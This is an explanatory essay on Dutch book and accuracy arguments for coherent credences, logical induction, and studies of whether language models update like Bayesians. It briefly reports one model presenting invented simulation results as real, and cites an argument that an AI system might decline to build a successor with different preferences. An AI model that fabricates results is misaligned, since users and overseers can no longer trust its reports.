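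If she is certain to forget, a bettor can sell her a contract on last night's spaghetti for 0.99 and buy it back in a year for 0.1, for a sure profit of 0.89. The dominance argument gives a similar result, because her two credences have a total Brier penalty of about 0.81 if she ate spaghetti and 0.99 if she didn't, whereas a credence of 0.5 at both times would total 0.5 either way. But she can choose only today's credence, not the one she will have after forgetting. Judged by her present credence, 0.99 has an expected penalty of about 0.01, compared with 0.80 for 0.1. Expected accuracy therefore gives her a good reason to keep her present belief, although sure loss and dominance both count against having a credence of 0.99 now and 0.1 later. Pettigrew and Briggs accept that an agent with an unavoidable flaw may have to choose between being consistent and being reasonable.

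Hitchcock tried to dismiss the bets against the spaghetti eater on the grounds that she will presumably have forgotten the first bet as well, so the bettor is exploiting information she lacks. This doesn't cover Christensen's example, in which someone has taken a drug that in an hour will make him believe he can fly. His memory will be fine, and he could do the bettor's calculations himself, but he still shouldn't treat his future belief as evidence that he will be able to fly. Briggs distinguishes bets that reveal incoherence from bets that reveal self-doubt. The distinction fits these cases well, because both people have good reason to distrust their future selves, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Briggs doesn't define incoherence precisely.

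### Can language models apply Bayes' rule?

Whether language models conditionalize depends heavily on whether they can work through the problem before answering. In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested this with two tasks. In ProteinWorld, a model identifies an invented protein from the results of experiments. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the exact distribution of results for each protein, so there is a correct answer for comparison. The test had five worlds, each with eight proteins and six experiments. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal, and the standard for comparison is the model's own judgement of how each animal would fit each individual answer, combined using Bayes' rule.

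Five open models departed from Bayes' rule after only a few pieces of evidence when they answered without written reasoning. By the end, an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments or questions gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points higher than any of the models did. The three newer models could also reason at length before answering, which made them much more accurate. In one ProteinWorld case, two proteins remained plausible after the first experiment, and the result was about 29 times as likely for one as for the other. Since the starting probabilities were equal, the correct posteriors were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning and the correct figures with it. In 20 Questions, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

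A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and in one case it reported invented results. It gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. With a tool for running code, it wrote a correct simulation and gave the same protein 0.266. When instructed not to simulate, it gave two of the four proteins a probability of 0, although their correct probabilities were 0.162 and 0.261. This is a serious mistake for an agent that conditionalizes, because no later evidence can raise a credence of 0.

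These results show that fairly recent models, though no longer among the strongest, can do Bayesian calculations on clearly stated problems. The results are weaker evidence about how models revise their own opinions, because ProteinWorld supplies all the probabilities. 20 Questions comes closer to testing this, and the models did worse on it.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude reported with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. The two were close, though the difference was statistically significant. But 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. In those cases Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 1 for any prior above 0, so the close match is little evidence of how the models update on weaker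 evidence.

### Do models expect their own beliefs to drift?

Another test doesn't require knowing the correct posterior. If a model updates coherently, its present probability should equal the average of its possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely it considers each one. Statisticians call this the martingale property. For example, a model that gives answer A a probability of 0.6 can move to 0.7 if its next answer is A and to 0.45 if it isn't, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6.

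A coherent predictor's probabilities shouldn't drift on average as it reads its own answers, because those answers give it no systematic reason to move its beliefs in either direction. Fabian Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violated this property in artificial tasks, such as predicting random numbers. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answered the same question many times in a row, with their earlier answers visible, and the researchers read the probabilities of the options directly from the network. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities violated the property by drifting over roughly the first five answers, then settled.

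Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by putting up to five answers that the model had given independently into the prompt, and by fine-tuning the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones. Combining the two methods worked best. On a set of commonsense questions, the repeated-answer prompt alone had cut Llama's accuracy from 78% to 50%. Fine-tuning with one answer in the prompt brought it back to 78%.

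Calibration improved less reliably. On the commonsense questions, Llama's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.107 when each question was asked directly to 0.067 with fine-tuning and five answers in the prompt. But with one answer in the prompt, the gap on a set of science questions rose from 0.125 to 0.194. This isn't surprising, because the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian updating but not sufficient. The stubborn forecaster who always stays at 0.4 also satisfies it, since they correctly expect to be at 0.4 tomorrow.

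Language models also fail a related test. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that the models' predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt, even when the order carries no information.

### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Training can bring a model's updating much closer to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recommending flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights, then learned which one the user preferred. The 624 possible users differed in how much they cared about departure time, duration, stops and price, and the model had to infer these preferences from the user's choices.

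A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly predicted 58% of users' choices after one round and 81% after five. The original Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely better than guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 45% to 51%, and human participants from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models. They trained one to imitate an assistant that always recommended the flight the user preferred, and the other to imitate the Bayesian program, including its mistakes.

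| Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

*Accuracy after five rounds.*

So the Bayesian program's guesses were better training data than the correct answers, probably because the guesses depend only on what the user has revealed so far, which the model can also see. In early rounds, the correct answers depend partly on preferences that nobody could yet infer, which makes them a less reliable guide to what the evidence supports.

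The skill also transferred to tasks outside the training. Gemma's accuracy on hotel recommendations was 37% originally, 53% after training on correct answers and 66% after training on the Bayesian program. For shopping with real product descriptions, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. All the models did worse with 500 human users, whose choices often didn't match their stated preferences, than with simulated users. The models trained on the Bayesian program still improved from round to round with the human users.

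Good recommendations don't show that a model holds and updates anything like a credence. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for one inside the same models, mainly Gemma. The version trained on the Bayesian program agreed with that program's recommendations 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers 69%. Simple statistical models could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, but more accurately from the version trained on the Bayesian program.

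The researchers then altered these internal states to represent a different belief about the user, such as a strong preference for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The version trained on the Bayesian program scored 77% on this test. The other version scored 52%, close to chance, so its recommendations hardly depended on the beliefs they could read from it.

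Tsvilodub and colleagues also calculated the best flight from the preferences they had read from each network. For the version trained on the Bayesian program, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, which suggests that its remaining errors come mostly from imperfect beliefs rather than from failing to act on them. For the other version, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so the network contained information about the user that its choices didn't reflect.

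## Coherence for reasoners with limited computing power

Probably no computer can calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, so a credence of 0.5 that it is a 1 seems sensible. But the standard betting and accuracy arguments both count against that credence.

Arithmetic determines the digit, so it is the same in every consistent world. Suppose it is 1. Then "the digit is 1" and "the digit is 0" have the truth values (1, 0) in every consistent world, and the only coherent credences are 1 and 0. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would sell for 0.5 a contract that pays 1 if the digit is 1, and would therefore be certain to lose 0.5. Their Brier penalty is also 0.5, while credences of 1 and 0 have no penalty. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the digit is 0. Under both the betting and accuracy arguments, coherence therefore requires certainty in the right answer.

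*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives the same result from the axioms. If the claim about the digit is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" entails it. A coherent reasoner cannot give a proposition more credence than it gives to anything that proposition entails, so it must be as sure of the claim about the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Hájek's point that an agent could discover a sure loss by reasoning alone is weaker here, because the reasoning would take more steps than anyone could complete. The bettor would also have to know a digit that the agent doesn't.

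### Why coherence is hard to check

Limited computing power is a problem even without difficult arithmetic. *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) gives an example with four prices. A contract on A costs 0.40 and one on B costs 0.50, while buyers offer 0.30 for "A and B" and 0.70 for "A or B". A bettor who buys the first two contracts and sells the other two makes 0.10, because the payouts cancel in all four combinations of truth and falsity for A and B. With 100 basic claims, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Doty gives a computer-checked proof that finding the guaranteed profit from a set of bets is equivalent to MaxSAT, a standard hard problem that asks how many formulas in a list can be true together.

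Checking whether a set of credences is coherent is also hard. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to verify, but a fast method for finding solutions would also give us fast methods for many other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them.

If any probability distribution matches *m* credences, then some distribution that uses at most *m* + 1 worlds also matches them. Coherence is therefore easy to verify from a short list of worlds and their weights, but finding such a list is hard. Suppose someone has credence 1 in each of many conditions, such as the constraints on a school timetable. These credences are coherent exactly when some world meets every condition, so a fast test of coherence would also be a fast way to check whether any given set of constraints has a solution.

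*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that estimates made with limited computation can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, since obeying them takes computation too.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues repair the betting argument by limiting what the bettor can compute and judging the reasoner over an unlimited period.

1. A theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences every day.
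2. The reasoner announces a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day. The prices are its credences.
3. Traders are computer programs that see the prices and place orders. The time a trader needs on day *n* may grow only as fast as some fixed power of *n*.
4. Each day, the traders' holdings are valued in every world that the proved sentences have not yet ruled out.

A trader exploits the reasoner if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

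For example, suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one contract a day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks 0.5 a day. From then on, it gains 0.5 a day with no further risk, so it exploits the reasoner. If the reasoner instead priced a claim about a remote digit of π at 0.5, a trader whose program happened to contain the digit could profit only until the reasoner corrected the price.

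Traders must also change their orders gradually as prices change. Caie's P, for example, is true exactly when its own price is below 0.5, so a trader that bought below 0.5 and sold at 0.5 or above would profit at any price. If its orders change gradually, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct a logical inductor. Each day, their algorithm combines more traders, gives each a limited budget, and finds prices at which the combined orders gain almost nothing.

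The price of each sentence eventually settles, because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high infinitely often. The settled prices are also coherent. Suppose that A and B can't both be true, but the settled price of "A or B" is less than the sum of the settled prices of A and B. A trader can wait until the theorem prover has shown that A and B exclude each other and the prices have almost stopped moving. It can then buy "A or B" and sell A and B every day, and its profit grows without limit.

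Logical inductors also learn patterns before they can prove them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The price on day *n* of "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if running the program on that input would take far longer than *n* days. The sum of the prices for the three separate outputs also approaches 1. If nobody can efficiently predict distant decimal digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

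These guarantees don't constrain a logical inductor's prices on any particular day. It could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, because one bad day allows only a limited profit. Also, no program can compute in general how long its prices will take to become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem, when its price would rise above any given level below 1 and stay there. Then, for any sentence, we could search simultaneously for a proof and for a day when its price is too low for a theorem. One search would have to succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence never approaches 1. The program would therefore let us decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible for any program.

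The choice of traders is also partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method would work with faster, simpler traders, but the reasoner would learn fewer patterns. Their criterion is a plausible standard for a reasoner that keeps learning, but it can't show that anyone's present credences are irrational.

### Bounded inductive agents

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. Its agent faces a series of decisions, and in each one it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers hypotheses, each of which specifies an option to take and the reward it should bring.

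The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

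Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment, whose size varies by round, and a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly that amount. Its promises are always accurate, so the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually be at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays more than this on average, so the estimate must also eventually be at least about 0.5. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, its average reward must be at least about the average of the larger of the payment and 0.5 in each round. It can earn this only by taking the payment in nearly every round where the payment is above 0.5 and the bet in nearly every round where it is below.

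If the agent can recognise an option with a guaranteed reward, such as declining a set of bets, it will earn at least that reward on average in the long run. It therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit, but may lose money over any finite number of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory could tell a limited reasoner what odds to accept on a single unproved conjecture.

They leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would make the agent's estimates coherent. This matters for the betting argument because an agent can learn to avoid sure losses even though no one has shown that its credences are coherent.

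### Widening the set of worlds

The accuracy argument can be repaired by considering all the worlds the reasoner has not yet excluded, even those that logic excludes. Pettigrew (2020) takes this approach in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, which builds on a 1967 idea of Ian Hacking's to develop a Bayesian theory that permits logical ignorance.

The dominance theorem still holds because its proof works for any finite set of worlds. Someone who knows only that the digit of π is 0 or 1 has two worlds to consider, like the forecaster who is unsure about rain. Credences of 0.5 in each digit are now undominated, while credences of 0.6 in each are still dominated.

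The same change can excuse the gambler with credence 0.3 in a six and 0.2 in an even number, if the gambler hasn't realised that six is even. On learning this, the gambler can rule out the world where the die lands on six but not on an even number. If the gambler had treated the two propositions as independent, discarding that world and rescaling the others would change the credences to about 0.08 in a six and 0.26 in an even number.

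But any credences are coherent for someone who has excluded nothing. If the forecaster hasn't noticed that exactly one of "rain" and "no rain" must be true, all four corners of the square count as possible worlds, so credences of 0.6 in each are coherent. Pettigrew therefore also explains when logical ignorance is irrational.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to impossible worlds with the example of a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate. It is hard to describe an impossible situation in which the player's move was safe. Schwarz thinks the player fails to access what they know, rather than being ignorant of it. The dominance theorem needs only a list of truth values, not a full description of such a situation. But the example shows that it can be unclear which worlds someone has excluded, since the player knows the rules and can see the board.

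In *Rational Illogicality*, Williams considers people who are unsure about logic itself, for example because of the paradoxical sentence "this sentence is not true". He develops a version of probabilism that gives logic no special role.

If the set of possible worlds can change, both arguments need a reason for choosing one set over another. Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, shows that this choice affects which agents are open to a Dutch book. George Orwell was Eric Blair, and on a standard view of names this is true in every metaphysically possible world. If those are the relevant worlds, any agent less than certain that Orwell was Blair is open to a Dutch book. If the relevant worlds are instead those where the agent has its actual credences, any agent unsure what its own credences are is open to one.

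Mahtani considers three responses. The first is to combine all the possible readings. Nearly everybody would be irrational if failing on one reading were enough, since one possible reading counts only the actual world, and nobody would be if it took failing on all of them. The second is to accept every reading, each with its own sense of "irrational", but the word would then mean very little. The third is to choose the reading on which the right people count as irrational, but this assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Mahtani concludes that neither theorem can justify any norm of rationality.

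This seems too strong. If we test a reasoner's beliefs against the worlds they have not excluded, they can see a fault in those beliefs using only what they have worked out. That is a reason to use those worlds, and it doesn't depend on whom we already consider irrational. But it supports a more modest norm than probabilism, since it requires coherence only with what the reasoner has worked out.

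### Traders limited to a few claims

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) limits how many claims a trader can bet on at once. At level 2, a trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on two phrasings of the same claim. At level 3, it can also bet on groups such as A, B, and "A and B". At level *k*, it can bet on any group of up to *k* claims linked by one of the chosen rules of inference.

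The largest profit such a trader can guarantee per unit of stake equals the largest distance from coherence within any one of these groups. This follows from applying the result about arbitrage profit to each group separately. Checking every group is manageable when *k* is fixed. For example, 100 claims form 161,700 groups of three, each with at most eight worlds.

A forecaster's credences can be coherent within every small group of claims and still be far from coherent overall. Suppose exactly one of 100 runners will win a race, the forecaster has credence 1/3 in each, and the rules cover mutually exclusive claims. Any three of these credences sum to 1, so no trader limited to three runners can guarantee a profit. But all 100 sum to more than 33, so a trader who could bet against every runner would be guaranteed a profit of about 0.32 per unit of stake.

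If credences fail the check at some level, moving to the nearest ones that pass improves the Brier score in every world, by the same proof as before. Suppose the forecaster's credence in each of the 100 runners is 1/2, so that every pair passes but groups of three fail. Moving to the nearest credences that pass for groups of three, which are 1/3 in each runner, cuts the penalty from 25 to about 11.4 whoever wins. Fully coherent credences of 1/100 would cut it to 0.99. A limited reasoner can therefore guarantee an improvement without finding fully coherent credences.

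The NP-completeness result concerns checking whether arbitrary credences are coherent. Dragonevskiy infers from it that any limited system can be coherent only up to some level, but some coherent credences are easy to produce. If the basic claims can be true or false in any combination, a system can pick one combination and give every compound claim credence 1 or 0 accordingly. Its credences will be perfectly coherent, though usually inaccurate. It is harder to be coherent while also respecting the evidence and all the known connections between claims.

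### Whether the repairs agree

For a finite list of credences, the betting and accuracy arguments still agree if they use the same widened set of worlds, but they can disagree when the traders are limited. Suppose a forecaster has credence 1/3 that each of 100 runners will win a race. Traders who can each bet on only three runners can't guarantee a profit against the forecaster, yet a credence of 1/100 in each runner would be more accurate whoever wins. The arguments agree again if accuracy is also compared on only three runners at a time, much as Kelley compares infinite sets of credences part by part.

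This forecaster's credences of 1/3 are still dominated when the set of worlds is widened, because anyone who knows that no two runners can both win has excluded every world with two winners. Pettigrew's repair allows a reasoner to be unaware of some logical facts, but still requires it to combine the facts it has, which can be an NP-complete problem. The repair would avoid this requirement if a world counted as excluded only after the reasoner had examined it individually. But a reasoner with 100 claims could examine only a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰ combinations of truth values, so nearly any credences would be permissible.

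A reasoner can also be a logical inductor without being coherent over the widened worlds, or the reverse. A logical inductor may give "1 + 1 = 2" a credence of 0 on day 23, long after proving it, even though a credence of 1 would be more accurate in every world it hasn't excluded. Conversely, a reasoner could keep credence 0.5 in each claim about the slow program's output until it proves that claim, however many earlier claims have turned out true. Its credences can be coherent every day over the worlds it hasn't excluded, but it isn't a logical inductor, because a trader can buy a contract on one unproved claim at a time and gain 0.5 whenever a proof arrives.

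For a system tested only once, logical induction therefore sets no standard, while Dragonevskiy's levels provide one that is practical to check, though incomplete.

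## What each argument predicts about training

The dominance theorem compares one set of credences with another, and the Dutch book theorem describes what a bettor could do to an agent. Neither theorem describes how credences change, so a forecaster could keep credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain indefinitely without contradicting either. Using either argument to predict whether training makes an AI system coherent requires extra premises about what training penalises and what the system can learn.

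### Incoherence as avoidable loss

The accuracy argument seems to apply directly to language models, because pretraining minimises the log score. If a model's credences are incoherent, some coherent alternative has a lower score whatever the truth is, so training that keeps lowering the score should eventually remove the incoherence. This inference relies on four premises.

- Training scores all the related claims, not just some of them.
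- It scores them against the truth.
- The model is able to represent the coherent alternative.
- The training procedure is able to find it.

A toy case shows what happens when training scores a claim but never its negation. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about claims of one kind, 70% of which are true. It has two adjustable numbers: x is its probability of "yes" when the question is about a claim, and y is its probability of "yes" when the question is about the claim's negation. The training data contain only questions about the claims themselves. The average log penalty is

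−0.7 ln x − 0.3 ln(1 − x),

which is lowest at x = 0.7. Since y doesn't appear in the formula, training never changes it. If y started at 0.5, it stays there, and the two answers sum to 1.2. However long the training lasts, a bettor can still earn a guaranteed 0.1 per unit of stake.

Adding questions about the negations solves the problem in principle, because the best value of y is then 0.3, no matter how few of these questions there are. But if only one question in a thousand is about a negation, the training signal for y is roughly a thousand times weaker than the signal for x.

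Real networks don't store a separate number for each question. If a network has learned that "not" reverses an answer, it can be coherent about negations that weren't in its training data. But shared machinery can also cause incoherence. Suppose a network ignores the word "not", so x and y are always equal, and three-quarters of the questions are about claims and a quarter about negations. The right answer is "yes" in 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of cases, so training settles on 0.6 for both, which gives the lowest loss this network can reach. This is the same mistake the rain forecaster makes. The network can't answer 0.55 and 0.45, which would score better on this mix of questions whether a given claim was true or false.

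*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic account of which errors pretraining removes. The paper measures a model's confidence by sampling many replies and grouping those with the same meaning. Suppose the model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would help. It then assumes, with partial proofs, that pretraining leaves no easy adjustment that would reduce the loss. An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

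Correcting some incoherence is an easy win in this sense. If a model gave probability 0.6 to every claim and 0.6 to every negation, lowering every answer to 0.5 would reduce the loss, because exactly half of those propositions are true. But a calibrated model can still be incoherent if its errors average out, like the forecaster with credence 0.5 in each of "rain", "snow" and "rain or snow". To correct a particular pair of answers, a model would have to work out how it would answer one question while answering the other.

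The next-token loss does not compare the two answers. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) proposes scores for how likely a model is to satisfy a logical constraint. These scores change smoothly with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so developers could in principle add them to the loss.

### Coherent about text but not about the world

A language model's token probabilities form a coherent distribution over texts, but the probabilities it gives in answer to "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" don't have to sum to 1, because the two questions are different prompts. Any pair of answers is consistent with some distribution over texts, including 0.6 for both.

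The answers that predict text best are sometimes incoherent as credences about the world. Dragonevskiy proves this with an example in which two authors each write half of the training text. One always asserts a certain claim and the other always denies it. Each has a typical style, which they use with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between style and author. If ρ is 0.4, each author writes in their own style 70% of the time and in the other's style the rest of the time.

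By Bayes' rule, a text in the first author's style has a 0.7 probability of being by the first author. The best possible predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in that style and 0.3 in the other. A bettor can buy one share in the claim from the model at 0.3 and sell one back at 0.7. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.4 whether or not the claim is true, or 0.2 per unit of total stake.

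More data or a larger network won't close this gap, because it exists at the exact minimum of the loss. The best predictor answers 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other, and its average log penalty is 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a predictor that answers 0.5 in both. The ranking reverses if we score the answers against the truth of the claim. The summed Brier penalty is then 0.58 for the first predictor and 0.50 for the second, whether the claim is true or false. The dominance theorem still holds, but pretraining scores the model on what authors wrote, not on whether the claim is true.

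The gap also depends on how much the authors disagree, so the theorem implies large gaps for disputed claims and small ones for settled facts. For example, if the author who asserts the claim wrote 99% of the text, the best answers would be about 0.996 and 0.977. Within either style, the best predictor is coherent because its probabilities for the claim and its negation sum to 1. Dragonevskiy attributes incoherence within a single format to limits on what the network can represent.

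One can reasonably object that the two answers involve no mistake, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees that the predictor reasons correctly about its training text, but replies that a person who questions a deployed model chooses the wording freely, so the wording is no longer evidence about the claim. He requires equal prices only for rewordings that the deployer has declared equivalent in meaning. Pretraining rewards only simulation of the training text, so it favors different answers in the two styles, although a good adviser should give the same answer in both.

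This is a good reply as long as the model treats a user's question like any other text. But a model might learn, for example from fine-tuning on questions and answers, that a user's style is weak evidence of who is right. The gap could then shrink without any penalty for inconsistency.

### Must next-word predictors be exploitable?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are incoherent because they choose words by their probability. He assumes that a model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, and attributes the incoherence to how the model turns them into a reply.

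Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model is unsure which of three hypotheses gives their correct likelihoods.

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A user asks about A, B and "A or B" in separate sessions, and the model always gives its most probable reply. It answers 30% for A and 40% for B, as in hypothesis 1. But it answers 30% for "A or B", because hypotheses 2 and 3 both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. If each bet pays $100, the model buys the bets on A and B for $70 in total and sells the bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens.

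Goldstein constructs a money pump similarly. A model can divide its probability among several preference orderings, each of them consistent. It may then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6. Sampling replies at random makes this worse, because the model can then give contradictory answers to the same question.

These examples show that next-word predictors can be exploitable, but not that they must be. If hypothesis 1 had a probability above 0.5, its figures would always be the most probable replies, and the answers would be coherent. Goldstein notes this, but he expects models to be too uncertain to give any hypothesis a probability that high, because text about likelihoods is as varied as any other text and training discourages extreme predictions.

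The same token probabilities also imply a coherent set of answers. Weighting the three hypotheses by their probabilities gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". Averaging many random replies would give approximately the same numbers.

The architecture also doesn't prevent a model from putting nearly all its probability on the reply "21%". Goldstein replies that such certainty would make the model worse at predicting text. But this applies to the pretraining objective, and other objectives reward the certainty. Suppose the probability of A is 0.21, and a developer applies the Brier score to the number the model states. Always answering 21% gives the lowest expected penalty. Always answering 30% raises the expected penalty by 0.0081, and drawing at random from the three replies raises it by 0.0069.

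Goldstein also accepts that a model could in principle answer coherently if the user asks all the questions in one conversation, because it can then make later answers fit earlier ones. His argument therefore gives good reason to expect incoherence from a purely pretrained model that answers each question separately and directly, but not from every system built on next-word prediction.

### Why rewarding right answers isn't enough

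After pretraining, developers often train models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is not proper, because it in effect scores the model by absolute error. If the model answers "yes" with probability x, its expected reward is 1 minus the expected absolute error of x. The model gets the highest expected reward by always giving the likelier answer, so its token probabilities and repeated samples no longer show how sure it is.

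The resulting answers can still be coherent, but they aren't always. A model that always answers "yes" to rain and "no" to no rain has coherent credences of 1 and 0 by this measure. But suppose the model is asked whether each of three evenly matched runners will win a race. "No" is right two times out of three, so the model should always answer "no". Its credence is 0 for every runner, although one of them must win, so a bettor could buy contracts on all three for nothing and be sure of a payout.

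If the model also states how confident it is, a reward that depends only on the answer doesn't score the stated confidence, just as y isn't scored in the toy case. Nakkiran and colleagues derive calibration only for models trained on a proper loss, and they report that reinforcement learning breaks calibration.

### Would capable agents learn to avoid exploitation?

The betting argument produced a well-known forecast about AI before today's language models existed. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that an agent's rivals have an incentive to find its inconsistencies and take its money. Markets therefore push agents towards rationality, much as natural selection removes weaknesses that competing species exploit. These pressures remove only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, but Omohundro expected self-improving AI systems to examine their own design and remove every weakness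 they had the resources to fix.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed the argument further in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, someone has credence 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails. They would value a bet that wins 0.8 apples on heads at 0.48 apples, and one that wins 0.8 apples on tails at 0.56. Together the bets seem to them to be worth 1.04 apples, so they would trade a whole apple for the pair, even though it is certain to win them only 0.8.

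According to Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, training can reduce irrationality without targeting it as such, by discouraging particular wasteful acts. Reinforcement learning would do this if an agent kept paying for taxi rides in a circle. Perfect coherence would take too much computation, so the article predicts only that people won't be able to foresee any large violation of coherence by a highly optimised agent. Its reason is that a violation simple enough for people to foresee is also simple enough for the agent to remove. It allows for an exception if some form of training produces capable agents but overlooks a particular kind of incoherence. Pretraining may be such an exception, since in the case of the two authors it rewards a violation that anyone could foresee.

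Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) challenges the step from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility. He grants that Dutch books constrain credences, but points out that they don't constrain preferences. For example, an agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, even if someone adds a dollar to the egg. It could then swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If the agent can plan ahead and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never requires it to act against those preferences.

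A similar policy would protect incoherent credences. Pruss's level set integral provides one, since a forecaster who uses it and has bought one rain contract will refuse the other. Training that penalised only completed Dutch books might therefore teach an agent to refuse certain combinations of bets while both its credences stayed at 0.6.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts that full protection against exploitation would be worth the resources it takes. An agent loses nothing to exploitation that never happens, and an exploiter must know about the agent's inconsistency, want to use it and be able to. Such an exploiter could often defraud a coherent agent instead. Effort spent on consistency could also go towards, say, understanding financial markets better. Bales notes that companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote, which can produce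 circular preferences.

He also gives a reason to doubt Omohundro's point about self-improvement. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor might prefer A to C and pay to exchange C for A. The present system prefers C to A, so it has a reason not to build such a successor.

Bales still accepts a weaker claim that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems towards coherence, mainly in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also concludes that there will be some pressure towards coherence. The argument seems to support no more than this, because, as *AI prediction case study 5* points out about Omohundro's version, a theorem that inconsistent agents are exploitable doesn't imply that anything will make them consistent.

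### Losses that reach the weights

Exploitation can make a model coherent only if the model makes bets or similar choices, someone exploits them, and the losses change its weights. The last condition rarely holds in ordinary use, because a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed. A bettor could take money from it a thousand times without changing its credences, unless the developer noticed and trained it on the losses. Even during training, rare losses have little effect. If an exploiter offers both rain contracts in one episode in a thousand, the forecaster's sure loss of 0.2 lowers its average reward by only 0.0002.

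If training offers single contracts at random prices and pays out according to what happens, then by Schervish's theorem the average loss is a proper score. Adding more of these bets therefore doesn't test the betting argument separately from the accuracy argument. The training pressures described by the two arguments differ when the penalty depends only on inconsistency.

Andrews proposes a penalty of this kind, which adds the arbitrage profit on a model's answers about related events to the training loss. Andrews suggests comparing answers only within one assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model's answers should agree across roles. This restriction could leave the gap between the two authors' styles in place if the developer treats the styles as separate roles.

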